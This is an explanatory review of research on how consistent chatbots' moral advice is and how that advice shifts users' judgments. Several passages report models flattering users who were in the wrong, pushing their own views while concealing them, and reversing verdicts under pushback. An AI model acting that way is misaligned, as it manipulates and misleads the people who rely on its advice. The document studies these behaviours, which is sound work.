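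The sharpest disagreement is over the student's own values. Imagine two students in the same position, one who says that family comes before everything and another who says that nobody may stay out of a just war, perhaps because they grew up in cultures that teach these priorities. A chatbot that respects their values might tell the first to stay and the second to go, and explain to each that it relied on what he had said. For Stenseke and colleagues, this could be a justified and transparent departure from consistency. Someone who follows Hare can accept the different answers only if a person's convictions are part of what makes an action right for him, and many would deny that they are. The chatbot could avoid the issue by telling both students to stay if family comes first and go if it doesn't. But that leaves open whether family *should* come first, which may be what they wanted to know.

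The mothers also have a stake in the answer, though neither took part in the conversation, and each may need her son as much as the other does. If the chatbot relies only on the son's values, one mother keeps her son and the other loses hers because the sons believe different things. That difference in belief is a better reason for different answers than a change of labels, but the second mother could still fairly ask why her need counted for less.

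## How far models' moral answers shift, and what shifts them

A model's noise floor is the rate at which it disagrees with itself on identical text. A flip rate of 8% after trivial edits is worrying if the noise floor is 1%, but it means little if the noise floor is 10%, because many of those verdicts would have changed without the edits.

In published studies, models changed their moral answers in anywhere from almost none to more than two-thirds of cases. The rate depends on the model and the kind of change tested, but also on which cases the researchers chose, how they asked the question and what they counted as a changed answer.

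### The same text twice

Suppose the family-advice app answers a question about a loan with "you may stop paying" in 85% of runs and "you must keep paying" in the other 15%. If two users send it the same words, the chance that the first gets "may stop" and the second gets "must keep paying" is 0.85 × 0.15, or 12.75%. The reverse is equally likely, so 25.5% of such pairs get opposite answers, even though the model gives one answer almost six times as often as the other.

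This calculation is for a single case. If 85% is an average over many cases, fewer pairs may split. For example, a model might always give the same verdict in 70% of cases and give each of two verdicts half the time in the other 30%. It would give its more common verdict 85% of the time on average (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5), but only 15% of pairs would split (0.3 × 0.5).

Most measured rates of random variation are lower than this. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 2,939 Reddit posts through four models three times each, with moderately random sampling. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so on 86.6%. When the three verdicts are not unanimous, two of the three pairs usually disagree. Two users sending the same post would therefore get different verdicts from GPT-4.1 about 3% of the time and from DeepSeek about 9% of the time.

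Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, also found models mostly stable on retest. They gave six older models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked them to rate how wrong each act was on a five-point scale. They did this five times within five hours, shuffling the order. Differences between the acts accounted for about 77% of the variation in GPT-4's individual ratings and 51% of the variation in Gemini's. Most of the rest was inconsistency between runs. Averages over the five runs were steadier, so a model can have a stable moral profile even though its individual answers vary.

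These results probably overstate how stable the models would be on hard questions. Each description showed someone breaking a single moral norm, with no competing consideration. The opening prompt also told the models that their responses should reflect consistent moral reasoning. Even so, stability varied by subject. For acts of disloyalty, differences between the acts explained only about 5% of the variation in Gemini's individual ratings.

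### Labels and wording

Early studies found that models' moral answers were very inconsistent when questions were reworded. These include two from 2024: the SaGE paraphrase tests and a study by Yuan and colleagues of dilemmas in which both options are defensible. According to MINT Lab, leading models in Yuan's study showed only 60–80% agreement across different formulations of the same dilemma.

Some older models barely responded to the dilemma. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one group of people or another. The model had to choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". Renaming the options "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53% of the choices made by Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, while choosing at random would have changed about 50%. The renaming changed 20% of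 the choices made by the larger and newer Llama 3.1 70B.

Swapping the contents of the two cases led Mistral 7B to choose a different group of victims 78% of the time, more often than if it had answered at random. It tended to choose the case in a particular position, regardless of which group was there. One version of OLMo, another small model, answered "Case 2" 99% of the time.

Habits like these can look like moral views. An earlier study by Takemoto reported that models prefer to save some kinds of people over others. Oh and Demberg found that the study's scenarios put certain groups under "Case 1" about three times as often as under "Case 2", so a model that tended to choose "Case 1" appeared to prefer pets to humans and the old to the young. When they balanced the scenarios, some of the apparent preferences disappeared.

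Their figures include some chance variation, since they used random sampling and their comparison doesn't include an unchanged prompt. But chance alone can't plausibly explain a result of 78%.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva made milder changes to more detailed stories. For surface edits, they added a remark about warm weather, changed a trivial detail or removed one sentence. They also changed the point of view and, in a smaller sample, moved the judging instructions from the user's message to the system prompt. The table shows how often each model's verdict changed.

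| Model | Noise floor (three runs not unanimous) | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Instructions moved to system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 21% |

Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts on average, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva regard as largely within the noise floor. That is true of DeepSeek and Qwen, but GPT-4.1's flip rate was nearly twice its floor. The comparison also understates the effect of the edits, because the noise floor counts a post as unstable if its three runs don't all agree, whereas a flip means that one new run differs from the majority of three. If there were only two possible verdicts, chance alone would produce flips at between a third and two-thirds of the noise floor. Trivial edits therefore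 probably change a few verdicts in every hundred. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because removing a sentence can remove a relevant fact.

### Who tells the story

Changing the viewpoint flipped a much larger share of verdicts than trivial edits did. In one version, van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the story in the first person but dropped the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?", which flipped 21.3% of verdicts. In the other, they told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which flipped 27.3%. In one post, a man had given his partner a gaming chair and told the partner to keep it when they broke up. At least three of the four models changed their verdict when the story was retold about "the main person".

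For about 38% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same through the surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. The researchers conclude that models treat the narrator's perspective as evidence about the situation. The judging prompt may also have contributed to the flips, since the researchers adapted it to each format.

The models in this study chose among five verdicts, so a verdict could flip without reversing the advice. For example, a change from "the other person was at fault" to "no one was" counts as a flip, even though both clear the narrator. Across all edits to the stories, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. In 58% of those flips, or about 7% of all verdicts, the narrator went from blamed to cleared or the reverse. Only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, compared with 78% of Qwen's.

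The flips were concentrated in close cases. Verdicts that blamed the other person changed 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that blamed no one or everyone changed several times as often. When a model gave different verdicts on identical text, its verdict was also about twice as likely to flip after an edit. A company could therefore find some fragile answers by asking the same question several times, although a model that always gives the same answer to one wording may still change it when the wording changes.

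### How the question is set up

A model's answer also depends on how the company using it sets up the prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. On 100 unedited posts, asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of verdicts across the four models, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent verdicts when the same text was repeated, but moving the instructions changed 39% of its verdicts, the most of any model. A model that is consistent on repeated text may therefore still give different answers in another company's app.

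The researchers conclude that set-up matters more than any other factor they tested, but their sample exaggerates the difference. They drew equal numbers of posts from four verdict categories, so about half had a baseline verdict that blamed no one or everyone, the kinds most likely to change. In the full collection, more than half of the baseline verdicts blamed the other person, and those rarely change. The effect of set-up is real, but the 22% rate on this sample can't be directly compared with the 24% rate for viewpoint on the full collection.

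The largest change came from removing the instructions and sending only the story. About 55% of the verdicts then differed from those under the standard prompt. Models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of their answers, compared with 38.2% under the standard prompt, and gave no verdict in 21%. They usually offered sympathy and practical suggestions. Another language model had to sort these free-form replies into the five verdicts. Even two human annotators agreed on only 66% of the labels, though they agreed on 89% when deciding only whether a reply blamed the narrator. Some of the 55% is therefore disagreement about what a reply meant.

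This condition is closest to how people use chatbots, since few users ask for a one-word verdict. The harsh moral judgments that models give in many experiments may be partly due to the experimenters' instructions.

Longer reasoning did little to make verdicts more consistent. Four models that write out their reasoning before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the set-up changed, ranging from 17.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B. QwQ often went back and forth between alternatives without reaching a consistent conclusion. Models also re-examined their conclusions more often on the posts where their verdicts were least stable. Hard cases probably cause both, so this doesn't show that reconsidering makes a model less consistent.

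### What a contradiction rate of 78% means

*Incoherent by Design?* reports one of the highest figures, with contradictions in up to 78% of comparisons. In its best-known scenario, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes each morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. Nokhiz and colleagues wrote three prompts about this in terms of duty, collected an answer to each from three small models, and translated the answers into formal logic. They then compared each model's three answers in pairs, and seven of the nine pairs conflicted (78%).

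That was the worst of twelve combinations of scenario and ethical school. Across all twelve, there were 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. When the prompts used the language of duty, there were no conflicts over how to share a library budget or whether to dismiss a remorseful employee.

The prompts also differed in more than wording. Two of them each paired a claim about an action with the question of whether that action was morally correct. In one, the claim was that lying to the mother violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In the other, it was that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect her. These prompts concern opposite actions and contain arguments for opposite conclusions, so there is some reason for a model's answers to differ.

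Nokhiz and colleagues also counted some answers as conflicting when the verdict was not reversed. In Llama's answer to the first prompt, the lie was a possibly justifiable act of compassion, and its correctness depended on motives and consequences. In the answer to the second, correctness depended on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. The researchers counted these as conflicting because considering motives and consequences is not logically equivalent to being obliged to weigh honesty against harm, though most readers would see two versions of the same cautious answer.

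Other conflicts in the study were clearer. For example, one of Llama's answers described an equal division of the library budget as morally correct, while another accepted that favouring the busy branches could be justified. The study is better evidence that the framing changes small models' stated reasons than that users get opposite advice 78% of the time.

### Order, length and small talk

Tennant and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested larger and newer models in June 2026: GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They started from 200 dilemmas, half everyday human problems and half situations an AI agent might face. Each came with one argument for an action and one against. The researchers varied the order of the arguments, whether they arrived in one message or two, and whether the user favoured the action, opposed it or expressed no view. They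 also added a relevant new fact, an irrelevant remark or nothing, and put some versions of the remarks in capital letters. Testing every combination on all four models produced 48,000 simulated conversations.

Irrelevant remarks, even when written in capitals, had no detectable effect on any model's final advice. In this respect the newer models did much better than the small ones that changed their choices when the labels changed. The newer models also changed their advice in response to relevant new facts, which moved its score by up to 0.66 on average in the everyday dilemmas, on a scale from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). A language model did the scoring, and human raters gave exactly the same score 86% of the time on a sample.

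When the user gave the two arguments in separate messages, all four models leaned towards whichever came last. When both came in a single message, order had no significant effect on the average score. Across both formats, reversing the order changed whether the models advised for or against the action in 13–22% of cases, with the highest rate in Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest of the four. Splitting the arguments over two messages instead of one switched the advice in 10–24% of cases.

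The order in which someone gives the facts can shift a chatbot's moral answer. Suppose two men each ask a chatbot whether to repay a loan from a brother. Each says that he promised to repay it and that his brother now earns enough to manage without the money. The man who mentions the promise last is somewhat more likely to be told he should pay.

Tennant and colleagues turned off random sampling, but because of the cost they did not repeat the conversations with other random seeds. They therefore can't say how much of their 13–22% figure is noise, and some of the switches may be due to chance. But the switches favoured the later argument in all four models, which chance would not explain.

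### The user's opinion

The same experiment measured sycophancy. When the user said at the start what they thought they should do, GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved their final advice towards that view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points on a scale two points wide, or 2–6.5% of its range. In individual cases the shift reached 1.5 points, enough to turn firm advice one way into advice the other way.

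Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift towards the user, but it was also the least responsive to relevant new facts. In the dilemmas for AI agents, a new reason in favour of acting moved its score by only 0.15 on average. It may therefore resist flattery partly because its answers change little in general, which would be a fault when the user has learned something important.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report a much larger figure from Cheng and colleagues' work on social sycophancy, in which models affirmed conflicting moral perspectives in nearly half of the Reddit cases when given opposing framings of the same dispute. The two results are compatible because Tennant's user added one sentence of opinion to a fixed set of facts, while Cheng's test changed whose side of the dispute the model was given. Telling both sides that they did nothing wrong is consistent if no one was at fault. In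 other disputes, a model that clears whoever is speaking does what the family-advice app did with the two brothers.

Users can also pass on other people's opinions. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone rose by 4.3 percentage points, the largest effect of any short cue they tried. A model may be right to treat the reaction of people who know the narrator as weak evidence, but a user could easily have invented that reaction.

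### The model's own opinion

*Advising or Convincing?* (Pradhan, Fore and colleagues, November 2026) separated the user's influence on a model's verdict from the model's own. It tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 220 contested questions. Fifty of these were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report fraud despite a confidentiality agreement.

The researchers first made each model pick a side, six times per question, and treated its usual choice as its own position. In fresh conversations, a user then leaned towards one side or the other and asked for help. Two other language models scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score means the reply favoured the tested model's side. If *a* is the score when the user agrees with the model and *b* is the score when the user disagrees, the model's own influence is (*a* + *b*)/2 and the user's influence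 is (*a* − *b*)/2.

Suppose a model's own position is that the loan repayments must continue. It scores +3 when the user agrees and −1 when the user wants to stop. The user's opinion therefore has more influence on the answer (2) than the model's own position (1). A perfectly sycophantic model would score +4 and −4, and a perfectly stubborn one would score +4 both times.

On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra and two other models mostly followed the user, Grok pushed its own view, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. On the moral dilemmas, every model pushed its own view more than four times as hard as it did on policy. Sycophancy is therefore only part of the problem with moral advice, because two users with opposite leanings may both get the model's opinion.

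This influence is often hidden. Across all subjects, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when it conflicted with the model's own position and 16% of the time when the two agreed. Only 15% of the replies that criticised the user's position presented a view as the model's own. The share was 42% for Sonnet and 1% for Grok. These figures come from questions posed as hypothetical. All six models stated a view of their own somewhat more often when users described the decision as one they faced themselves.

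All six models could set their own positions aside and argue either side at nearly full strength when simply asked to argue for it. Their answers tilted toward their own positions when someone wanted advice.

Pradhan and colleagues also examined three models whose internals are open to researchers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers a network computes while processing text, to detect whether the model's own position agreed with the user's. On policy questions, Ministral 14B almost always sided with the user, but the probe still identified the side the model had chosen when forced to pick one, with 88% accuracy against a baseline of 53%.

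The researchers then altered those numbers to push each model away from its own side. Qwen3.8's average score on hypothetical questions went from +1.29 to −1.76, so it now argued for the other side. Ministral reversed too, although about half of its replies were garbled at full strength. At half strength, 96% were readable and its answers still moved in the same direction. Muse barely changed. Random changes of the same size did not reverse the advice. In at least two models, then, the internal signal of disagreement with the user helps produce the tilt.

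The experiment used one English template for each kind of question, and nobody had checked the scoring models against human judgments. Reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. The figures may differ for a user who states no opinion or who continues the conversation.

### Existing and new arrangements

Models also tend to favour leaving things as they are. PsyPost describes experiments in which they endorsed inaction more often than humans did, even when acting might help more people. In October 2026, Wynes, Shah and Milardović reported a similar pattern in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, published in *Environmental Research Communications*.

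In one pair of prompts from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot says to keep it. The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom and equality, and ran each with losses from 1% to 100%, both as a new policy and as an existing one. Six chatbots produced 28,800 answers.

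Chatbots backed existing policies about 70% of the time and identical new ones about 34%, according to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026). In at least 36% of the matched pairs, they must therefore have supported the existing policy but not the new one. The pattern was similar across chatbots, so asking a second one would not have revealed it.

Whether a policy is already in force can matter morally, since people may have planned around it and repealing it has drawbacks of its own. Some preference for existing policies is therefore defensible, but the experiment doesn't show how much. The chatbots also showed no clear bias of this kind in advice on recipes or home heating.

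### From the laboratory to live products

None of these studies measures how often a product's users get inconsistent moral advice, partly because that rate depends on what people ask. If a model gives its more common verdict 60% of the time in close cases and 99% of the time in clear ones, two users who enter identical text would get opposite verdicts in 48% of close cases and about 2% of clear ones. If 10% of questions are close, about 7% of all pairs would get opposite verdicts. If 40% are close, about 20% would, even though the model is the same. Close cases may also make up a larger share of users' questions than of a benchmark's, because people don't need advice about obvious ones.

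The test conversations also differ from real ones. Tennant's simulated users followed a script of at most five turns, and in some conversations they pushed back on the advice with a new fact. A real user can keep arguing, add details over several days or stop reading after the first sentence. Tennant and colleagues also gave every model the same short system prompt, "You are a model capable of reasoning", while a commercial app may have pages of instructions about tone and forbidden subjects. Just moving instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts in one sample, so results from a bare model are a poor guide to what an app built on it will do.

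Test results also go out of date when a company replaces its model or edits the system prompt. Comparing Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Tennant's for Claude Opus 4.6 can't show whether Claude became more consistent, because the researchers used different dilemmas and counted changes differently.

The companies that run these products could measure the problem directly. With users' permission, they could sample real moral questions, send each one through the full product several times with small changes, and have people check whether the advice reversed. Outsiders can test a public chatbot, but they usually can't see its system prompt or tell whether the company changed the model between tests.

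## What inconsistent moral advice does to the people who receive it

One in ten American adults used chatbots for emotional support in early 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. Younger people seem to ask for more personal help. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having serious conversations with an AI instead of a person, and nearly half of adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. The relationship-advice figure comes from *Singles in America*, so it may not hold for married young people.

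These figures don't count moral questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer because it draws on the conversations themselves. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found that in roughly 6% the user was asking what to do in their own life. Health accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. Ethics was a separate, smaller category. But Anthropic classified each conversation by its most prominent topic, so a question about repaying a brother would probably count as money or relationships.

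Whether inconsistent answers hurt these people depends on whether moral advice from a chatbot changes what they think, whether they notice the change, and whether inconsistency does harm beyond what any wrong answer would do. Researchers have good evidence that advice changes judgments and some evidence that people don't notice, but they have hardly tested whether inconsistency itself is harmful.

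### Contradictory advice about a trolley

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release, wording the question in several ways and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and they kept three answers of each kind.

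A week later they ran an online experiment in which each participant read one of the six answers and then judged one of two dilemmas. In the switch case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge case, saving the five requires pushing a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger. The researchers told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT, which they described as an AI-powered chatbot, and others that it came from a moral adviser. The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, three versions of the advice in each direction and two stated sources.

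The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents but analysed only the 767 (41%) who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had preregistered this rule, which makes sense for studying people who took in the advice. The effect may be smaller among people who skim a chatbot's answer.

The advice changed judgments in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority. In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), the researchers named ChatGPT as the source of the advice for some participants. Of these, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for the sacrifice, and 25% after reading an argument against it. When the researchers named a moral adviser instead, the figures were 72% and 17%.

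In the 2023 paper, Krügel and colleagues describe the effect as almost the same whether or not people knew that the advice came from a chatbot. That is fair for the switch case, but in the bridge case the gap between people given the two kinds of advice was 38 points with ChatGPT named and 55 points without. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Naming the chatbot may therefore have weakened its influence, but most of it remained.

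### Whether people notice

When asked, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This figure alone doesn't show that anyone was mistaken. Suppose 44% of people would approve of the push without advice. Then ChatGPT's arguments raised approval by 19 points in one group and lowered it by 19 in the other. If nobody moved against the advice, 81% of people would be right to say that it made no difference to them.

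Better evidence comes from what participants said they would have thought without the advice. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so the groups should have held similar opinions beforehand. If people could set the advice aside, the groups should also have given similar answers about what they would have thought without it. But those who had read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to say they would have approved of it anyway. Some had apparently adopted ChatGPT's position and believed it was their own. Others may have known the advice swayed them and been reluctant to admit it a moment later, which would produce the same pattern.

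Participants had less confidence in the other participants than in themselves. Only 67% thought the others would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical.

### Newer models and other dilemmas

The ChatGPT of December 2022 was an early model, and later ones may not contradict themselves on this question in the same way. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* tested later models on the trolley questions 1,000 times each and found that GPT-4o's answers were split, while o1-mini almost always approved of the sacrifice. Both of those models are now old too. The finding that advice sways people depends less on which model gives it, and later experiments have mostly supported it.

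The 2025 follow-up by Krügel and colleagues, published in its final form as *Justification optional*, had 1,269 participants. Some read a recommendation with an ethical argument, and others read only the recommendation. The advice shifted judgments again, and including an argument did not increase the effect, whether people thought the advice came from a chatbot or a human. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma, which would explain why people don't need reasons, but this remains a conjecture.

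*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024), a study in Japan, included a group that judged the dilemmas without advice, which the 2023 experiment lacked. Of the 111 people in this group, 50.5% approved of the switch and 22.5% approved of the push. Another 1,814 people each read an argument written by GPT-4 and then did one of four tasks, two of which were the trolley dilemmas. The advice moved opinion on the switch in both directions but had no detectable effect on the push. Ikeda suggests that arguments may do little to overcome strong feelings about pushing someone to their death. The American participants in the 2023 experiment did shift on the push, so culture or the wording of the advice may also matter.

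People who find decisions difficult were more likely to report that the advice had changed their answer, while trust in AI made no difference. If undecided people are the most influenced by advice, it may have the most effect in close cases, where models' verdicts are also least stable. The people most likely to follow an arbitrary verdict could then also be the most likely to receive one.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how advice affects people's judgments about everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote generous advice, which argued for keeping the promise, and selfish advice, which argued for taking the extra money. In the first experiment, 189 people in the UK read one kind of advice and marked what should be done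 on a 100-point scale. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy.

### Distrust and high ratings

The participants in that experiment rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, even though he was no more persuasive. Larger studies have also found this gap between trust and influence. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones but still moved their judgments towards an AI's advice. Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) told people that an algorithm based its advice on convicted criminals, and the algorithm still influenced their decisions as much as an impartial human adviser did.

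Distrust also weakens once people read what a model has written. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They gave GPT-4 one of his replies as an example of style and had it answer the same letters. Ordinary participants, business students and a small panel of academics and clergy rated the two sets about equally useful without knowing which was which. When made to choose, they preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time, though the preference was statistically clear only among the ordinary participants.

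The researchers then asked 642 other people whose advice they would want. People chose the human expert's 72.6% of the time before seeing any advice, 53.2% of the time when they saw both answers with labels, and 46.3% of the time when they saw both without labels. Dillion and colleagues had found something similar in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), where Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert's.

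According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributed the Wharton result to the model's persuasiveness and its finding a "cultural average". If he is right, the ratings may partly measure how familiar an answer sounds. The ratings also don't measure whether the model's advice is consistent from one run to the next, because participants judged only one of its answers to each letter.

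People would not always have rated the opposite verdict as highly. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated generous advice at 79 out of 100 on average and selfish advice at 39. Yet in the second experiment, selfish advice shifted answers by 22 points on average, compared with 15 for generous advice. People may have started out closer to the generous end, which would have left selfish advice more room to move them.

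### Flattering advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring damage to relationships than studies that record shifts on a slider. They ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in a dispute taken from Reddit, where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either affirmed or criticised them.

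Afterwards, participants rated how much they felt they were in the right and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table compares those who received affirming replies with those who received critical ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
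| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real disputes, where willingness to repair fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale. But these effects came from a single conversation about something people had lived through and presumably already had views on. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

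Participants preferred the affirming replies, rating their quality 9 to 15% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. Believing that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but didn't reduce its effect. The effect was larger for people who saw the adviser as objective, and participants often called the flattering models "fair" or "honest". So someone can be swayed by a chatbot that only repeats their own view while believing they have had an outside opinion.

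The experiments had no neutral group, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. But comparing affirmation with criticism is right for studying inconsistency, because a chatbot that clears a man when he tells his story one way and blames him when he tells it another is giving him one or the other depending on his wording. The results give a rough idea of how the reply he gets could affect him.

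Whether he is worse off depends on whether he was in the wrong. In the imagined disputes the forum had decided that he was, so an affirming reply misled him. Nobody established who was at fault in the real disputes, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also measured intentions straight after the advice and didn't follow what happened to the relationships.

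Anthropic found flattery in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of guidance conversations overall. It notes that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed people's minds or whom they would have asked instead. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned also seeking support elsewhere, which might reduce the effect of a bad answer.

### When people can see that a model is unreliable

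People might discount a chatbot's advice if they saw it contradict itself. Most of the research on this uses factual questions. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), researchers showed people several answers to the same prompt. Some participants took agreement among the answers as a sign that the model was right, and one said frequent disagreement would lower their trust in it.

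Losing confidence in an answer doesn't necessarily lead people to a better one. In an experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), inconsistent explanations lowered people's confidence in their own answers by about 11% and their rating of the model's justification by about 22%, compared with consistent explanations, but had no reliable effect on how many questions they got right. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT gave one participant 2008 as the year Tesla introduced its first car, then later changed it to 2006. Across that study, people's confidence shifted, but they revised their answers in only 3 of 47 instances.

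People may react differently to contradictory moral advice than to contradictory facts. Someone who gets two dates for the same event knows that at least one is wrong and can look it up, but someone who gets two verdicts on a quarrel might conclude that the case is close or keep whichever verdict suits them. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred affirming replies, which makes the second reaction plausible, but they didn't have a choice of verdicts.

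The closest test with moral advice is the second experiment by Landes and colleagues. The researchers told 490 participants that they were helping to test a new system called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o with hidden instructions. For some participants, the instructions were to give useless advice. One person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share and got advice to try daily sessions of interpretive dance and keep three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated this version −33 and the useful version 38.

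AdviceAI then gave everyone a sensible-looking argument about the laptop or a similar dilemma. Selfish and generous advice pushed answers 24 points apart among people who had seen the useful version and 29 points apart among those who had seen the useless one, a difference that chance could easily explain. People who had just watched the system fail therefore followed it about as readily as those who had not. One sensible answer was also enough to bring the useless version's average rating back to about zero.

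A third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for the final recommendation. Recommending the higher price without giving reasons moved answers 7 points in the selfish direction, and adding good reasons did not increase this shift. Absurd reasons, which mentioned sentient laptops and fortune-telling squirrels, moved answers 7 points the other way. The researchers hadn't predicted this reversal and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people check each piece of advice for obvious faults and defer to it if they find none.

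If so, people will have trouble noticing the kind of inconsistency that tests of models reveal. Each verdict comes in a separate conversation with a respectable argument attached, so it passes the check. People mainly see a contradiction when a model changes its answer within one conversation. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its answer after the user objected. Anthropic doesn't report what the user thought of the reversal.

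### Whether inconsistency itself does harm

None of these studies directly tests whether the inconsistency of moral advice is itself harmful. ChatGPT contradicted itself in the trolley experiment, but each participant read only one of its answers. The harm that Cheng and colleagues describe comes from affirming people who were wrong, and a model can flatter people consistently. AdviceAI gave bad advice without contradicting itself. The studies that did show people contradictory answers used factual questions.

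Krügel and colleagues' results show that random variation in a model's advice carries over into its users' judgments. If ChatGPT had argued for the sacrifice in half of all conversations, 44% of its users would have approved of the push, and at least 38% would have judged differently if they had received the opposite reply. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT "corrupts rather than improves" its users' moral judgment, but the experiment had no measure of which judgment was correct, so it can't show that anyone's judgment got worse.

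Suppose a woman judges 70% of moral questions correctly on her own, but on one question in five she adopts a chatbot's verdict instead. If the chatbot's verdicts are no better than a coin toss, her accuracy falls to 66% (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%). It would fall to the same 66% if the chatbot always gave the same verdict on the same case but was right about only half of all cases. The loss comes from the chatbot's inaccuracy, so making it more consistent would help her only if it also became more accurate.

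Inconsistency could still have an effect over a longer period. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of AI advice to military cadets, proposes research on whether people who receive repeated advice gradually adopt the adviser's moral outlook. A chatbot with no settled outlook might change its users' values less than a consistent one. Users might also learn that they can keep asking until they get the answer they want.

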